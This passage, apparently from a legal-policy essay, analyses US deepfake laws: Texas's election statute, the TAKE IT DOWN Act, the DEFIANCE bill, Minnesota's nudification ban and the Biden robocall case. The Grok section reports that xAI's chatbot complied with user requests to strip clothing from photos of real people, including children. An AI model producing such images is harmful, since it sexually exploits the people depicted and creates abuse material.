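Rachlinski also defends concrete cases, because people often reason better about them. In one puzzle, people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, and fewer than 25% get it right. When the same puzzle is about checking a bar for underage drinkers, about 75% do. A drafter who pictures an actual phone call may notice that the bill covers only video. Legislators can also go badly wrong when they write in the abstract. Congress aimed the alternative minimum tax at a small number of wealthy tax avoiders, and it grew into a major source of revenue.

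Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of Schauer's argument but thinks he overlooked a corrective. Judges search earlier decisions for analogies, which makes them consider more than one set of facts. Legislators don't have to do this, but a committee could get much the same benefit by testing a draft against a dozen variations on the event that prompted it before voting.

Schauer himself wanted courts to decide the first case of a new kind narrowly and wait for more cases before announcing a general rule. By that standard, a narrow law after the first deepfake scandal is good practice. But if a problem persists, new disputes about it will keep reaching the courts, whereas a statute stays as it is until legislators choose to revisit it.

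### Texas's 2019 law, one feature at a time

Section 255.004 of the Texas *Election Code* makes it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication or distribution within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The definition covers any video made to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen. The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious class in Texas.

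Suppose a campaign worker fakes a video of a rival candidate taking a bribe and posts it ten days before the vote, hoping people will believe it. The law clearly covers this. Each row of the table changes only one feature of this case.

| Change to the bribe video | Still covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is an audio recording | No | The definition requires a video |
| It is a still photograph | No | The definition requires a video |
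| The worker posts it 31 days before the vote | No | It is outside the time window |
| The worker edits real footage by hand, without AI | Yes | The definition does not mention AI |
| It shows an election official destroying ballots | Yes | Any real person counts, if the aim is to influence the result |
| It shows an election official announcing a false polling date | Probably | Speaking would have to count as "performing an action" |
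| An invented newsreader announces the false polling date | No | It does not depict a real person |
| A stranger reposts it, knowing it is fake | No | The offender must also have created the video |
| It carries a label saying it is fake | Unclear | Labels are not an exception, but they make intent to deceive hard to prove |

The law is narrow in the medium, timing and acts it covers, but broad in the people depicted and the technology used. A law modeled on a scandal about a candidate would probably have protected only candidates. The most serious gap may be that the law doesn't cover people who repost a video, since a fake usually does its damage when it is spread by people who had no part in making it.

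Other Texas offenses cover some of these variants. Section 255.005 makes it a crime to misrepresent one's identity in a campaign communication in order to influence an election, which could apply to a caller who uses a cloned voice to pose as a candidate. It would not apply to someone who passes off a fake recording of a bribe as a leak, because that person isn't pretending to be anyone else. Another part of section 255.004 prohibits misrepresenting the true source of a campaign communication. But according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024), Texas's highest criminal court ruled against that provision on First Amendment grounds in *Ex parte Stafford*, which involved an activist accused of sending text messages in the names of rival candidates. A defendant could now raise a similar objection to section 255.005.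 The gap in coverage of audio was therefore smaller in 2019 than it is today, although the wording of the deepfake offense has not changed.

The 30-day limit is unlikely to come from any scandal. The same chapter of the code already regulated what broadcasters could charge for political ads in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, so time windows were familiar to drafters. The law probably covers only video because the word "deepfake" was still closely tied to face-swapped clips at the time.

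Texas legislators have tried to close these gaps. *S.B. 1044*, which the state Senate passed in 2023, would have extended the law's time limit to 90 days. In 2025, *H.B. 401* would have deleted the time limit, and *S.B. 893* would have removed it as part of a longer rewrite. *H.B. 556*, from the same year, would have replaced "deep fake video" with a term that included images, audio recordings, radio broadcasts and written text. None of these changes had reached the code by August 2026, when it still listed 2019 as the section's latest amendment. Some legislators knew about the gaps, so they remain not only because lawmakers failed to foresee them in 2019.

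### The slowed Pelosi video

In May 2019 a conservative Facebook page posted a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, in which she seemed drunk. Someone had slowed a real speech to about 75% of its original speed and adjusted the pitch of her voice to hide the change (Carver 2024, *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*). The video had over two million views within about a day. It involved no AI, so it was not a deepfake in the usual sense.

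Whether the Pelosi video is structurally similar to a deepfake depends on how the act is described. It isn't similar if the act is generating a fake with AI, but it meets all three conditions if the act is altering a recording so that a real person seems to behave in a way she never did. The broader description is better, because viewers who thought Pelosi was drunk had no reason to care which software was used.

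Texas's definition does not require AI either, but it does require that the video show an action that did not occur. Pelosi gave the speech but did not slur it, so a court could go either way on that question. The timing more clearly puts the video outside the law, because she did not face voters again until California's primary in March 2020. The video also almost certainly does not explain why the Texas law covers only video, since it spread in the last days of the 2019 legislative session, too late to affect the bill. Someone who compared only the features of the video and the law would wrongly conclude that the video had shaped the law's scope.

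California is a better test because the bill's sponsor there, Assemblyman Marc Berman, did cite the video. Two months after it appeared, he used it to illustrate his bill against manipulated media of candidates in the 60 days before an election. The bill, which became law later that year, covered simple edits as well as sophisticated deepfakes. Because the video involved no AI, it may well have led to a broader law than a typical deepfake would have.

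The Pelosi video, however, would have fallen outside the 60-day window by more than seven months. This counts against the idea that laws copy the timing of the events that trigger them, and is a counterexample to Schauer and Zeckhauser's view that a legislature almost always solves the case that moved it. Opponents at the hearing doubted that there was a gap. The state's news publishers noted that the *Washington Post* had exposed the video within days, and argued that more speech was the proper remedy.

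### The photo of a Georgia mayor

On September 6, 2026, an anonymous account posted a picture of Bianca Motley Broom, the mayor of College Park, Georgia, kissing a man who was not her husband. Next to it was an apparently real photo of the two of them talking at a hotel bar. In *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say*, Reed Williams (2026) of the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* quoted a Georgia Tech professor who was "99.99999%" certain the kiss was fake. Everything except the mayor and the man was in exactly the same position in both pictures, and the professor thought someone had probably asked an AI program to make them kiss.

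Georgia has a law against AI-generated intimate images, but Rhone thinks it probably does not cover this picture, because the picture shows neither nudity nor clearly explicit content. If the person who made the picture had also removed the mayor's clothes, the law would probably apply.

The two harms are less obviously similar in structure. The act is the same, and a takedown order or a lawsuit could reach both, but the harm comes about in only partly the same way. The kiss hurts the mayor mainly if people believe she had an affair. Rhone argues that it also let people humiliate her even though they knew it was fake, which is closer to how a fake nude does harm. The picture more closely resembles a political deepfake, since it spreads a false belief about an elected official's conduct. Georgia's legislators stopped short of a broad law on AI in campaigns in 2026 because of free-speech concerns.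 Even a law like Texas's would not have covered the picture, because it is not a video and appeared about a year before the next mayoral race.

The mayor may still have a remedy. She told reporters that she was considering all her legal options, and Georgia's defamation law does not depend on whether a picture is explicit. Rhone objects that the mayor would first have to find out who was behind an account with an apparently fictitious name and prove what that person intended. Whoever made the picture knew it was false, but people who merely shared it may not have. Because Motley Broom is a public official, a suit against them would have to meet the *Sullivan* standard.

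## Sexual deepfakes

Most American laws on sexual deepfakes, like Georgia's, cover only nudity or sexually explicit content. Legislators largely took this limit from the "revenge porn" statutes they had already written for real photographs, rather than from the famous cases, which mostly involved fake nudes. The cases seem to have influenced when bills moved more than what the bills covered, with one possible exception in Minnesota.

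### From Reddit to Virginia

Reddit users began making face-swapped pornography in 2017, and the practice had many victims rather than being a single scandal. Virginia was the first state to respond, in 2019. According to MultiState, it added explicit deepfakes to its revenge-porn law, which punished people who maliciously shared or sold nude pictures of someone to coerce, harass or intimidate them. The same conditions then applied to fakes.

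The amended law fits the case of a man who posts a fake of his former girlfriend to punish her, but not that of the Reddit users, many of whom presumably made the videos for their own enjoyment and bore the women no ill will. If the Reddit videos had shaped the wording, a drafter would have dropped the intent requirement first.

The problem then grew for several years. MultiState cites researchers who counted 113,000 uploads to 35 explicit deepfake sites in the first nine months of 2023, 54% more than in all of 2022. Among the states that acted that year, Louisiana and Texas passed laws that protected only minors. These took effect in August and September, according to the table of statutes in WashU Law's *Explicit Images*.

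### Fake nudes at school

The best-known school cases came a month later, in October 2023. Classmates of two high school students took pictures from the students' social media profiles and ran them through "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. The students' families called for federal action at a hearing in June 2024, and that month Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the bill that became the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the law to the outrage over these cases.

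Cruz tied the TAKE IT DOWN Act to one victim. Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* reports that after the signing ceremony he praised the bravery of Elliston Berry, a Texas student whose classmates had passed around fake nudes of her. The House had approved the bill 409 to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*, and the president signed it on May 19, 2025.

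The Act is broader than Berry's case, which involved AI fakes of schoolchildren. It covers adults as well as minors, real pictures as well as fakes, and fakes made with any technology. The school cases also cannot explain the minors-only laws in Louisiana and Texas, which were in force before those cases. Berry's experience is easier to see in the Act's remedy. She described waiting months for someone to be held accountable, and the Act gives websites 48 hours to remove an image. But the deadline is weak evidence that her case shaped the text, because victims of ordinary revenge porn had also long wanted faster removal.

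### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers

Congress borrowed the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that let people sue over leaked pictures of themselves. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, an image counts as intimate if it shows an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or, for a female past puberty, nipple, or if it shows sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image made or altered by technological means that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine one.

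The Act punishes publishing such an image online, or threatening to. It does not punish making or keeping one. To convict someone of publishing a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the person did not consent to publication
- the picture shows something she had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

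The maximum sentence for publishing a fake is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it depicts a minor.

The second condition makes more sense for a leaked photograph than for a fake. If an actress has appeared nude in a film, a man who fakes a different nude scene of her could argue that the Act doesn't protect her because she has already exposed her body commercially.

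The offense involving minors has no conditions about consent or public concern, but it requires intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Actual harm is enough when the victim is an adult, but not when the victim is a minor. A pupil who posts a fake nude of a classmate only to show what an app can do might therefore escape this offense, while the same act against a teacher would count if it harmed her. A jury would probably infer intent to humiliate in most school cases. The gap is still odd, because the law's sponsor publicly credited a schoolgirl with helping to pass it.

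A bigger question is what "publish" means, since Congress did not define it. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an analysis for members of Congress, notes that a court could adopt the dictionary sense of making something generally known. Sending a fake nude to one other person would then fall outside the law. One federal court has read publishing to include Twitter direct messages, but courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Pupils can spread a fake through a school entirely by private message, so the Act could miss some cases much like those that prompted it.

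The removal rule took effect on May 19, 2026. It applies mainly to websites and apps that host user posts, not to email or internet providers. A victim, or someone acting for her, sends a signed notice that locates the image and states a good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. The site must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A cropped or newly generated version is not identical, so the victim may need to send another notice.

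The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims where to complain if a site misses the deadline.

It is unclear whether the removal rule covers deepfakes. The criminal sections treat "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal section mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could infer that Congress meant to leave fakes out. The opposite reading seems stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. It would also be strange for a law with "Deepfakes" in its full title to require websites to remove only real pictures.

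### The Taylor Swift images and a right to sue

The Swift images of January 2024 led to a different federal bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley introduced (TechYes, 2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has found sexual deepfakes of herself online, sponsored the House version. The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but it did not become law, and its sponsors tried again in the next Congress.

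The bill would let victims sue in federal court. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), they could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexually explicit deepfake of them, requested and received one, or held one intending to share it. The victim would have to show that the defendant knew there was no consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility, but would not have to show intent to harm. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with assault, stalking or harassment, and victims would have ten years to sue.

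This covers the Swift case well. An admirer who generates a picture of a singer for fun would be liable, and so would someone who labels the picture as fake. The label matters because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only fakes that look genuine "when viewed as a whole". A large "AI" stamp might make a picture fail that test, even though the picture would still humiliate the singer.

Neither the bill nor the TAKE IT DOWN Act is limited to celebrities. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) cites research on the forum 4chan in which people who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of nudification targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. If legislators had followed the Swift case and covered only celebrities, they would have excluded more than half of those targets.

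The bill's progress fits Kingdon's account of a ready proposal that waits for an opportunity. The bill had existed in some form since 2024, and the Senate passed the new version unanimously on January 13, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) attributes the vote to the uproar over X's chatbot. As of late November 2026, the House had not voted on the bill. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton, who says there are more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online, went to the Capitol that month to press for a vote. If the House doesn't act before this Congress ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

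### Which victims, and which acts

The federal Act does not displace state laws, so a victim's legal position still depends heavily on where she lives. Wisconsin's law is no longer limited to minors, though 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* uses the state as its example of a minors-only law. According to MultiState, the 2024 law treated obscene computer-generated images that appear to show an actual child as child pornography and made it a crime to produce or possess them.

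In October 2025 Wisconsin extended protection to adults, but against fewer acts. *2025 Wisconsin Act 34* makes it a crime to post, publish, distribute or exhibit a realistic fake of an identifiable person with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate that person. The law does not cover making a fake nude of an adult and keeping it, or sharing one for amusement.

Prosecutors warned Wisconsin legislators that requiring intent would make convictions difficult and recommended asking only whether the victim consented, according to The Daily Cardinal (2025), a student newspaper. The final text still requires intent, in wording that matches Virginia's older law. The Senate sponsor, André Jacque, justified the bill by citing the growing use of AI to harass people, in remarks quoted by Courthouse News. Neither that reason nor the text refers to a famous case.

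Michigan's law, signed in August 2025, is much broader on this point. Making a sexual deepfake of someone is itself a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail, if the maker knew or should have known that it would cause harm. Posting it makes the offense a felony, as does running a website or app for creating such images. 404 Media quotes wording about a reasonable person "viewing or listening to" the fake, so the law should also cover a sexual recording in a cloned voice, which the federal Act does not.

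California and Illinois at first offered victims only a right to sue, which can avoid some of the problems of proof in a criminal case. But the victim must then find the person responsible and pay a lawyer, obstacles that stopped Sabrina Javellana in Florida. California has since added criminal penalties.

### Grok and the tools themselves

Laws against making and sharing sexual deepfakes deal with individual users, but the Grok episode at the turn of 2026 drew attention to the software. Users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise stripped down. Techdirt, a technology blog, reports that Grok complied and that police later arrested several people for using it to produce child sexual abuse material.

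The DEFIANCE Act would cover only part of this scandal. It deals with sexually explicit images, so it probably wouldn't cover a picture of a woman in a bikini. According to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*, it would also create no liability for the platforms where people share the fakes. Courts might have to settle whether a company "makes" an image that its chatbot generates on request. Schauer and Zeckhauser expected legislators to solve the case that moved them, but here senators responded to the scandal with a bill that left out much of it.

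Minnesota went further in May 2026, becoming the first state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026). Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, the owner of a website, app or program may not let users nudify images of identifiable people, nudify such images for them, or advertise such a service. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and victims can sue for up to three times their losses.

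The ban does not apply to services that require the user's technical skill, defined as a substantial application of technological or artistic skill and judgment in controlling the result. A person who painted a fake nude by hand in an image editor would not make the editor's owner liable. Grok, which needs only a typed request, would get no exemption. The exception matches the danger described by the bill's Senate sponsor, Erin Maye Quade, who said companies let predators victimize people "with the click of a button", according to FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* (2026).

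Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, records the bill's introduction on February 26, 2025, about ten months before the Grok scandal, so Grok did not prompt it. The scandal could explain why the bill moved from a committee draft to the governor's desk between February and May 2026, although Minnesota's legislature is only in session for part of the year and victims of other tools testified at the hearings. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) has since cited the scale of Grok's output in defense of the law, which passed by 197 votes to 1.

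The scandal may also have influenced the wording of the drafts. *Bill Summary H.F. 1606 As Introduced* (Pampuch, 2026), by a legislative analyst, describes a ban on letting users nudify images. Her next summary, *Bill Summary H.F. 1606 First Engrossment* (2026), covers the bill as amended in March 2026 and adds a ban on nudifying an image on a user's behalf, which is what Grok did when it answered requests on X. A careful committee might have added this ban without Grok, though, because it also closes an obvious loophole for sites where customers upload a photo and staff nudify it. The exemption for technical skill first appears in the same amended version, so the amendments narrowed the bill in one respect while broadening it in another.

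Before the scandal, other states had written narrower bans on tools. Mai and colleagues compare Minnesota's law with one in Texas, which prohibits AI systems developed with the sole intent of producing abusive images, and one in Tennessee, which covers tools designed to create child sexual abuse material. The Texas and Tennessee laws probably would not cover a general chatbot that also undresses people in images. Minnesota's law depends on what the service does, regardless of its maker's intent.

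xAI sued in July 2026. Its complaint argued that the definition of "intimate part" takes in parts of the body that people routinely show in public, according to Fortune (2026). The definition comes from Minnesota's sexual assault law and includes the inner thigh and buttocks. xAI said the ban could therefore apply to shirtless men and harmless swimwear pictures, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports. Techdirt, which has no sympathy for the company, also thought the law far too broad. The state's reply, in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, was that legislatures have the power to stop tools that spread such images.

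A federal judge twice refused to suspend Minnesota's "nudification" ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. By then xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). In early October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*).

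### Four variants

Suppose a man uses an app to turn a holiday photo of a colleague into a realistic picture of her naked in a sex scene, and posts it publicly to humiliate her. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the Michigan and Minnesota laws and the DEFIANCE bill all cover this. Each row below changes one feature of this case.

| Change to the picture | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Michigan, 2025 | Minnesota tool ban (blocked) | DEFIANCE bill (pending) |
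|---|---|---|---|---|
| It shows her in a bikini, in a degrading pose | No | No | Possibly | Probably not |
| It is a written sexual story about her | No | No | No | No |
| He makes it and never shares it | No | Yes | Yes, against the service | Yes |
| It shows her clothed, drunk and covered in vomit | No | No | No | No |

The bikini picture is the clearest gap. Like the nude, it is an altered photo that sexualizes a real woman without her consent. It humiliates her in much the same way, and a website could remove it just as easily. Thousands of people saw pictures like it in January 2026. The federal Act would cover it only if the man added something on the list, such as sexual fluids. The woman could sue for defamation if viewers took the picture for real and it damaged her reputation, but a picture of someone in a bikini may not damage it at all. Minnesota's definition might reach the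 picture because a bikini shows the inner thigh, but xAI attacked that breadth in court.

A written sexual story about a real woman is a weaker example of a gap in the law. It may humiliate her, but readers do not mistake it for a recording of real events. A ban on sexual writing about real people would also affect novels and satire, so courts would probably strike it down. Older law covers the worst versions. She can sue for libel if the writer presents the story as fact, and harassment law may apply if he keeps sending it to her.

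The harm changes more than the table suggests when the maker keeps the picture private. The woman depicted may never find out, and if she does, the harm is a violation of her privacy, though no one else has seen the picture. Making such a picture is still a crime in Michigan, and in England and Wales, according to Mai and colleagues. US federal statutes on child sexual abuse material punish making one of an identifiable child. If the picture shows an adult, the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies only once the maker publishes it or threatens to, which at least covers blackmail.

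The drunk picture is similar to the photo of the Georgia mayor, and legislators have considered covering fakes like it. Public Citizen's table of bills on intimate deepfakes, last updated in October 2025, marks four as "broad", three of them because they covered all nonconsensual deepfakes. The bills came from Maryland, New Mexico, New York and North Dakota, and all four failed. Only about 40% of the decided bills in the table became law, so four bills would all fail about one time in eight by chance, and these failures are weak evidence of hostility to broad bills. But the bills show that at least some legislators thought of the wider problem, so a failure of imagination can't fully explain why laws are narrow.

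Washington State is a partial exception. Biometric Update reports that it has made willfully distributing a forged digital likeness a crime, separate from its rules on intimate images. A fake showing a colleague drunk might fall under that offense. Elsewhere, she would mostly depend on defamation and harassment law, or on her employer if the man responsible works with her.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

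A law may clearly cover a case but depend on something that nobody can reliably establish. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT examined which technical questions prosecutors, regulators and websites would have to answer to apply such laws.

One question is whether a picture shows a real person. Swapping a face or removing clothes starts from somebody's photograph, so the answer is usually clear. A fully generated picture may resemble someone only in part, and official guidance doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be or which features count. Face-matching software is unreliable here. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, it matched synthetic faces from six systems to real people in the training data, but reviewers found that some matches had no visible face and disagreed about whether others looked alike. Minnesota's ban partly avoids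 the problem because it is enough for the person in the picture to recognize herself.

It is also hard to separate nudify tools from image editors, because nudify tools use ordinary editing features such as repainting part of a picture. When researchers asked 155 face-swap services for nude results, 70% complied, though most of these services presumably advertise something more innocent. A user can also combine a general image model with a small add-on file trained on one woman's photographs, and neither part is a nudify tool alone. Minnesota's exemption adds to the difficulty, because it is unclear whether installing and combining such files counts as "technical skill". If it does, people who distribute the parts might escape a ban that covers a simple phone app.

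Laws that depend on intent, such as the one in Texas, pose a different problem. Many general models can produce abusive images, so this ability alone doesn't show that a model's maker intended it. Investigators would need other evidence, such as advertisements or saved prompts, and had no earlier prosecutions to guide them. Testing the model directly could create illegal images, and no American law exempts researchers who run such tests in good faith.

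Laws that ban tools "intended" for abuse are narrower in practice than they look, because they would mostly catch people who advertise that purpose. Those people are also the easiest for legislators to picture when they draft a bill.

### Removing lawful pictures

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act mostly object that its removal rule is too broad. Miers accepts that nonconsensual intimate images do serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" because of this rule. The criminal offenses have exceptions for matters of public concern, medical and educational uses, and several other purposes, but the removal rule has none of these. A photo of a naked protester might be newsworthy enough that posting it is not a crime, but a website could still have to remove it if the protester said she had not agreed to its publication.

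Sites also have an incentive to remove pictures, because they risk FTC penalties if they ignore a valid notice but are immune from lawsuits over pictures they wrongly remove in good faith. The Act has no penalty for a false notice, and the Congressional Research Service reports the objection that users have no way to challenge a removal. In 2024 Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told 404 Media that platforms might end up banning any edited video.

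Ruane's prediction goes further than the final text supports. A notice must concern an intimate image, which would rule out nearly every edited dance clip. The sender must also sign it, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that there was no consent. Some of the companies that now have to comply supported the bill. *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), also records support from survivors of deepfake abuse. Speed matters most to them because each day a picture stays up gives more people the chance to copy it.

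These replies do not address false notices about real intimate pictures. For example, an adult performer's rival could pose as her and demand that a site remove her work, and the site would have two days to work out who sent the demand. Defenders of the Act can cite rulings from the highest courts of six states, but these offer little guidance on the removal rule. They upheld laws that punished people for sharing intimate images without consent, and none of those laws required websites to remove pictures on request.

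The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against this kind of abuse, also worried that real complaints might go unanswered. It told the Verge that platforms friendly with the administration might feel safe ignoring them, while others might get too many false reports to find the real ones.

The DEFIANCE Act avoids these problems because it does not require websites to remove anything on request. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future sees this narrow scope as a reason to pass the bill. Its appeal to voters, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, says the bill's "specificity" protects online speech from censorship.

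## Election deepfakes and the 2024 Biden robocall

California and Texas passed the first election-deepfake laws in 2019, before any deepfake had affected an American election. The closest example was the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, which appeared after the Texas hearings had ended. Legislators who wrote laws on sexual deepfakes, by contrast, could point to women and girls who had already been harmed.

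### The laws of 2019

Legislators acted on predictions of what deepfakes might do. The Texas hearings on April 1 and May 6, 2019, which Goldberg transcribed, lasted 22 minutes in total. Senator Bryan Hughes warned that deepfakes could make it "almost impossible" for voters to judge what was reliable, and that politicians caught doing wrong might dismiss a real video as a deepfake. In California, Assemblyman Marc Berman gave much the same speech at three hearings, citing the Director of National Intelligence and the risk of foreign disinformation.

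Neither law would clearly have covered the fake that caused the most alarm five years later, a phone call in a clone of President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. The Texas law covers only video. The California law covered audio, but required an intent to injure a candidate's reputation or to deceive someone into voting for or against a candidate. Goldberg points out that the words "for or against" leave out fakes that persuade people to stay home.

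There was no famous case to cause these gaps. The legislators seem to have imagined a case in which a fake smears a candidate shortly before a vote, and written their laws to fit it.

### The call

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to potential voters in the state. A voice that sounded like Biden's dismissed Republican attempts to attract Democrats to their primary as "a bunch of malarkey", told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. In fact, voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

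The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, reconstructed the scheme from subpoenaed emails and texts. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant who says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states, organized the scheme. He wrote the script and added "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. An acquaintance who worked as a magician in New Orleans made the recording for $150, using software from the company ElevenLabs. Kramer then gave a robocall firm a list of likely Democratic voters and told it what number to display on their phones.

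Kramer deliberately chose the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden because Biden was not on the ballot. He found the number in federal campaign filings. The message told people to call it if they wanted no more calls, so confused voters began phoning the former chair during dinner that evening. The former chair spent the rest of the night and all of the next day correcting the message.

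Kramer at first kept his part secret. He sent the magician a news story about the calls with the comment "shhhhhhh", and said nobody could trace them. The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. He has since said he wanted to warn the country about unregulated AI. If so, he was an "availability entrepreneur", Kuran and Sunstein's term for someone who deliberately starts a scare to get a law passed. But his month of silence casts doubt on that explanation, as does the magician's claim that Kramer asked him to delete their emails.

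It is unclear whether the call kept anyone from voting. Biden won as a write-in candidate, and the three voters who later sued Kramer had all recognized that the call was fake and voted anyway.

### The laws that already applied

On February 6, the FCC told Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had put some of the calls on the network, to stop transmitting illegal robocalls. Two days later it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices. The ruling put AI calls under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, which are legal if the caller follows the rules, chiefly by getting consent, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The headline of the FCC's press release (2024) therefore exaggerated in announcing that the agency had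 made AI voices in robocalls illegal. The law covers wireless numbers as well as landlines, according to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), although Goldberg thought it covered only landlines.

The FCC's ruling applies to calls on any subject and in any artificial voice, including scams that use a clone of a relative's voice to ask for money. The Biden robocall may have sped up the ruling, but the FCC had already opened its proceeding on AI and unwanted calls in 2023, as the docket number shows.

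Kramer eventually faced seven laws, all of them in force before he made the call.

| Law | What it dealt with | Outcome for Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act | The false number on the recipient's phone | $6 million fine |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | An artificial voice, without consent | Liable in a civil suit |
| New Hampshire rule on recorded political calls | No statement of who paid | Liable in a civil suit |
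| New Hampshire rule on the origin of political calls | Pretending that Biden was calling | Liable in a civil suit |
| Voting Rights Act | Attempted intimidation or coercion of voters | Liable in a civil suit |
| New Hampshire voter suppression law | Trying to keep people from voting | Acquitted |
| New Hampshire candidate impersonation law | Posing as a candidate | Acquitted |

The largest penalty was for false caller ID and had little to do with AI. The FCC checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was so serious. A human impressionist using the same number would have broken the same law, and Kramer could have avoided this fine by displaying his own number.

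In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that the defense argued the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. The defense also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that the jury acquitted Kramer on every charge in June 2025. Juries do not give reasons, but both arguments would also make it harder to apply a deepfake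 law that protects only candidates.

The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organization, and three voters who had received the call brought the civil suit. A magistrate judge found Kramer liable on all four claims in October 2025, and the district judge approved the findings a month later in *Order* (McAuliffe, 2025). Each voter won $7,500. Kramer may no longer make automated election calls anywhere in the country that attribute invented words to someone without that person's consent, and the ban does not mention AI.

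The judgment is weaker precedent than the League's announcement suggested. Kramer never responded to the amended complaint, so the court treated the facts alleged in it as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree. The court had fuller arguments to consider when it decided that the call could count as attempted intimidation or coercion, because two of the three companies that carried the calls had contested the suit at that point. All three later settled.

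The two New Hampshire rules on political calls fit the Biden robocall best. The state House debated the rule on the origin of calls in 2009, after campaigns had made "deceptive and mean-spirited calls" in their rivals' names. The rule covers any call that contains information about a candidate or party, so it did not matter that Biden was not on the ballot.

The robocall is therefore a poor example of a harm that old laws missed, although the penalties under those laws were weak. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the fine, and the damages total $22,500.

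### What legislators said and what they wrote

The robocall came in the middle of the period Goldberg studied. Goldberg began with the 14 states that had enacted election-deepfake laws by the end of April 2024, then excluded four. New York and Mississippi had recordings only of floor debates, and the legislative websites of New Mexico and Oregon did not open from abroad. That left 25 committee hearings on ten bills, in which legislators spent 458 minutes on the bills, about 18 minutes a hearing. Goldberg marked each passage that described a danger and grouped the passages by theme.

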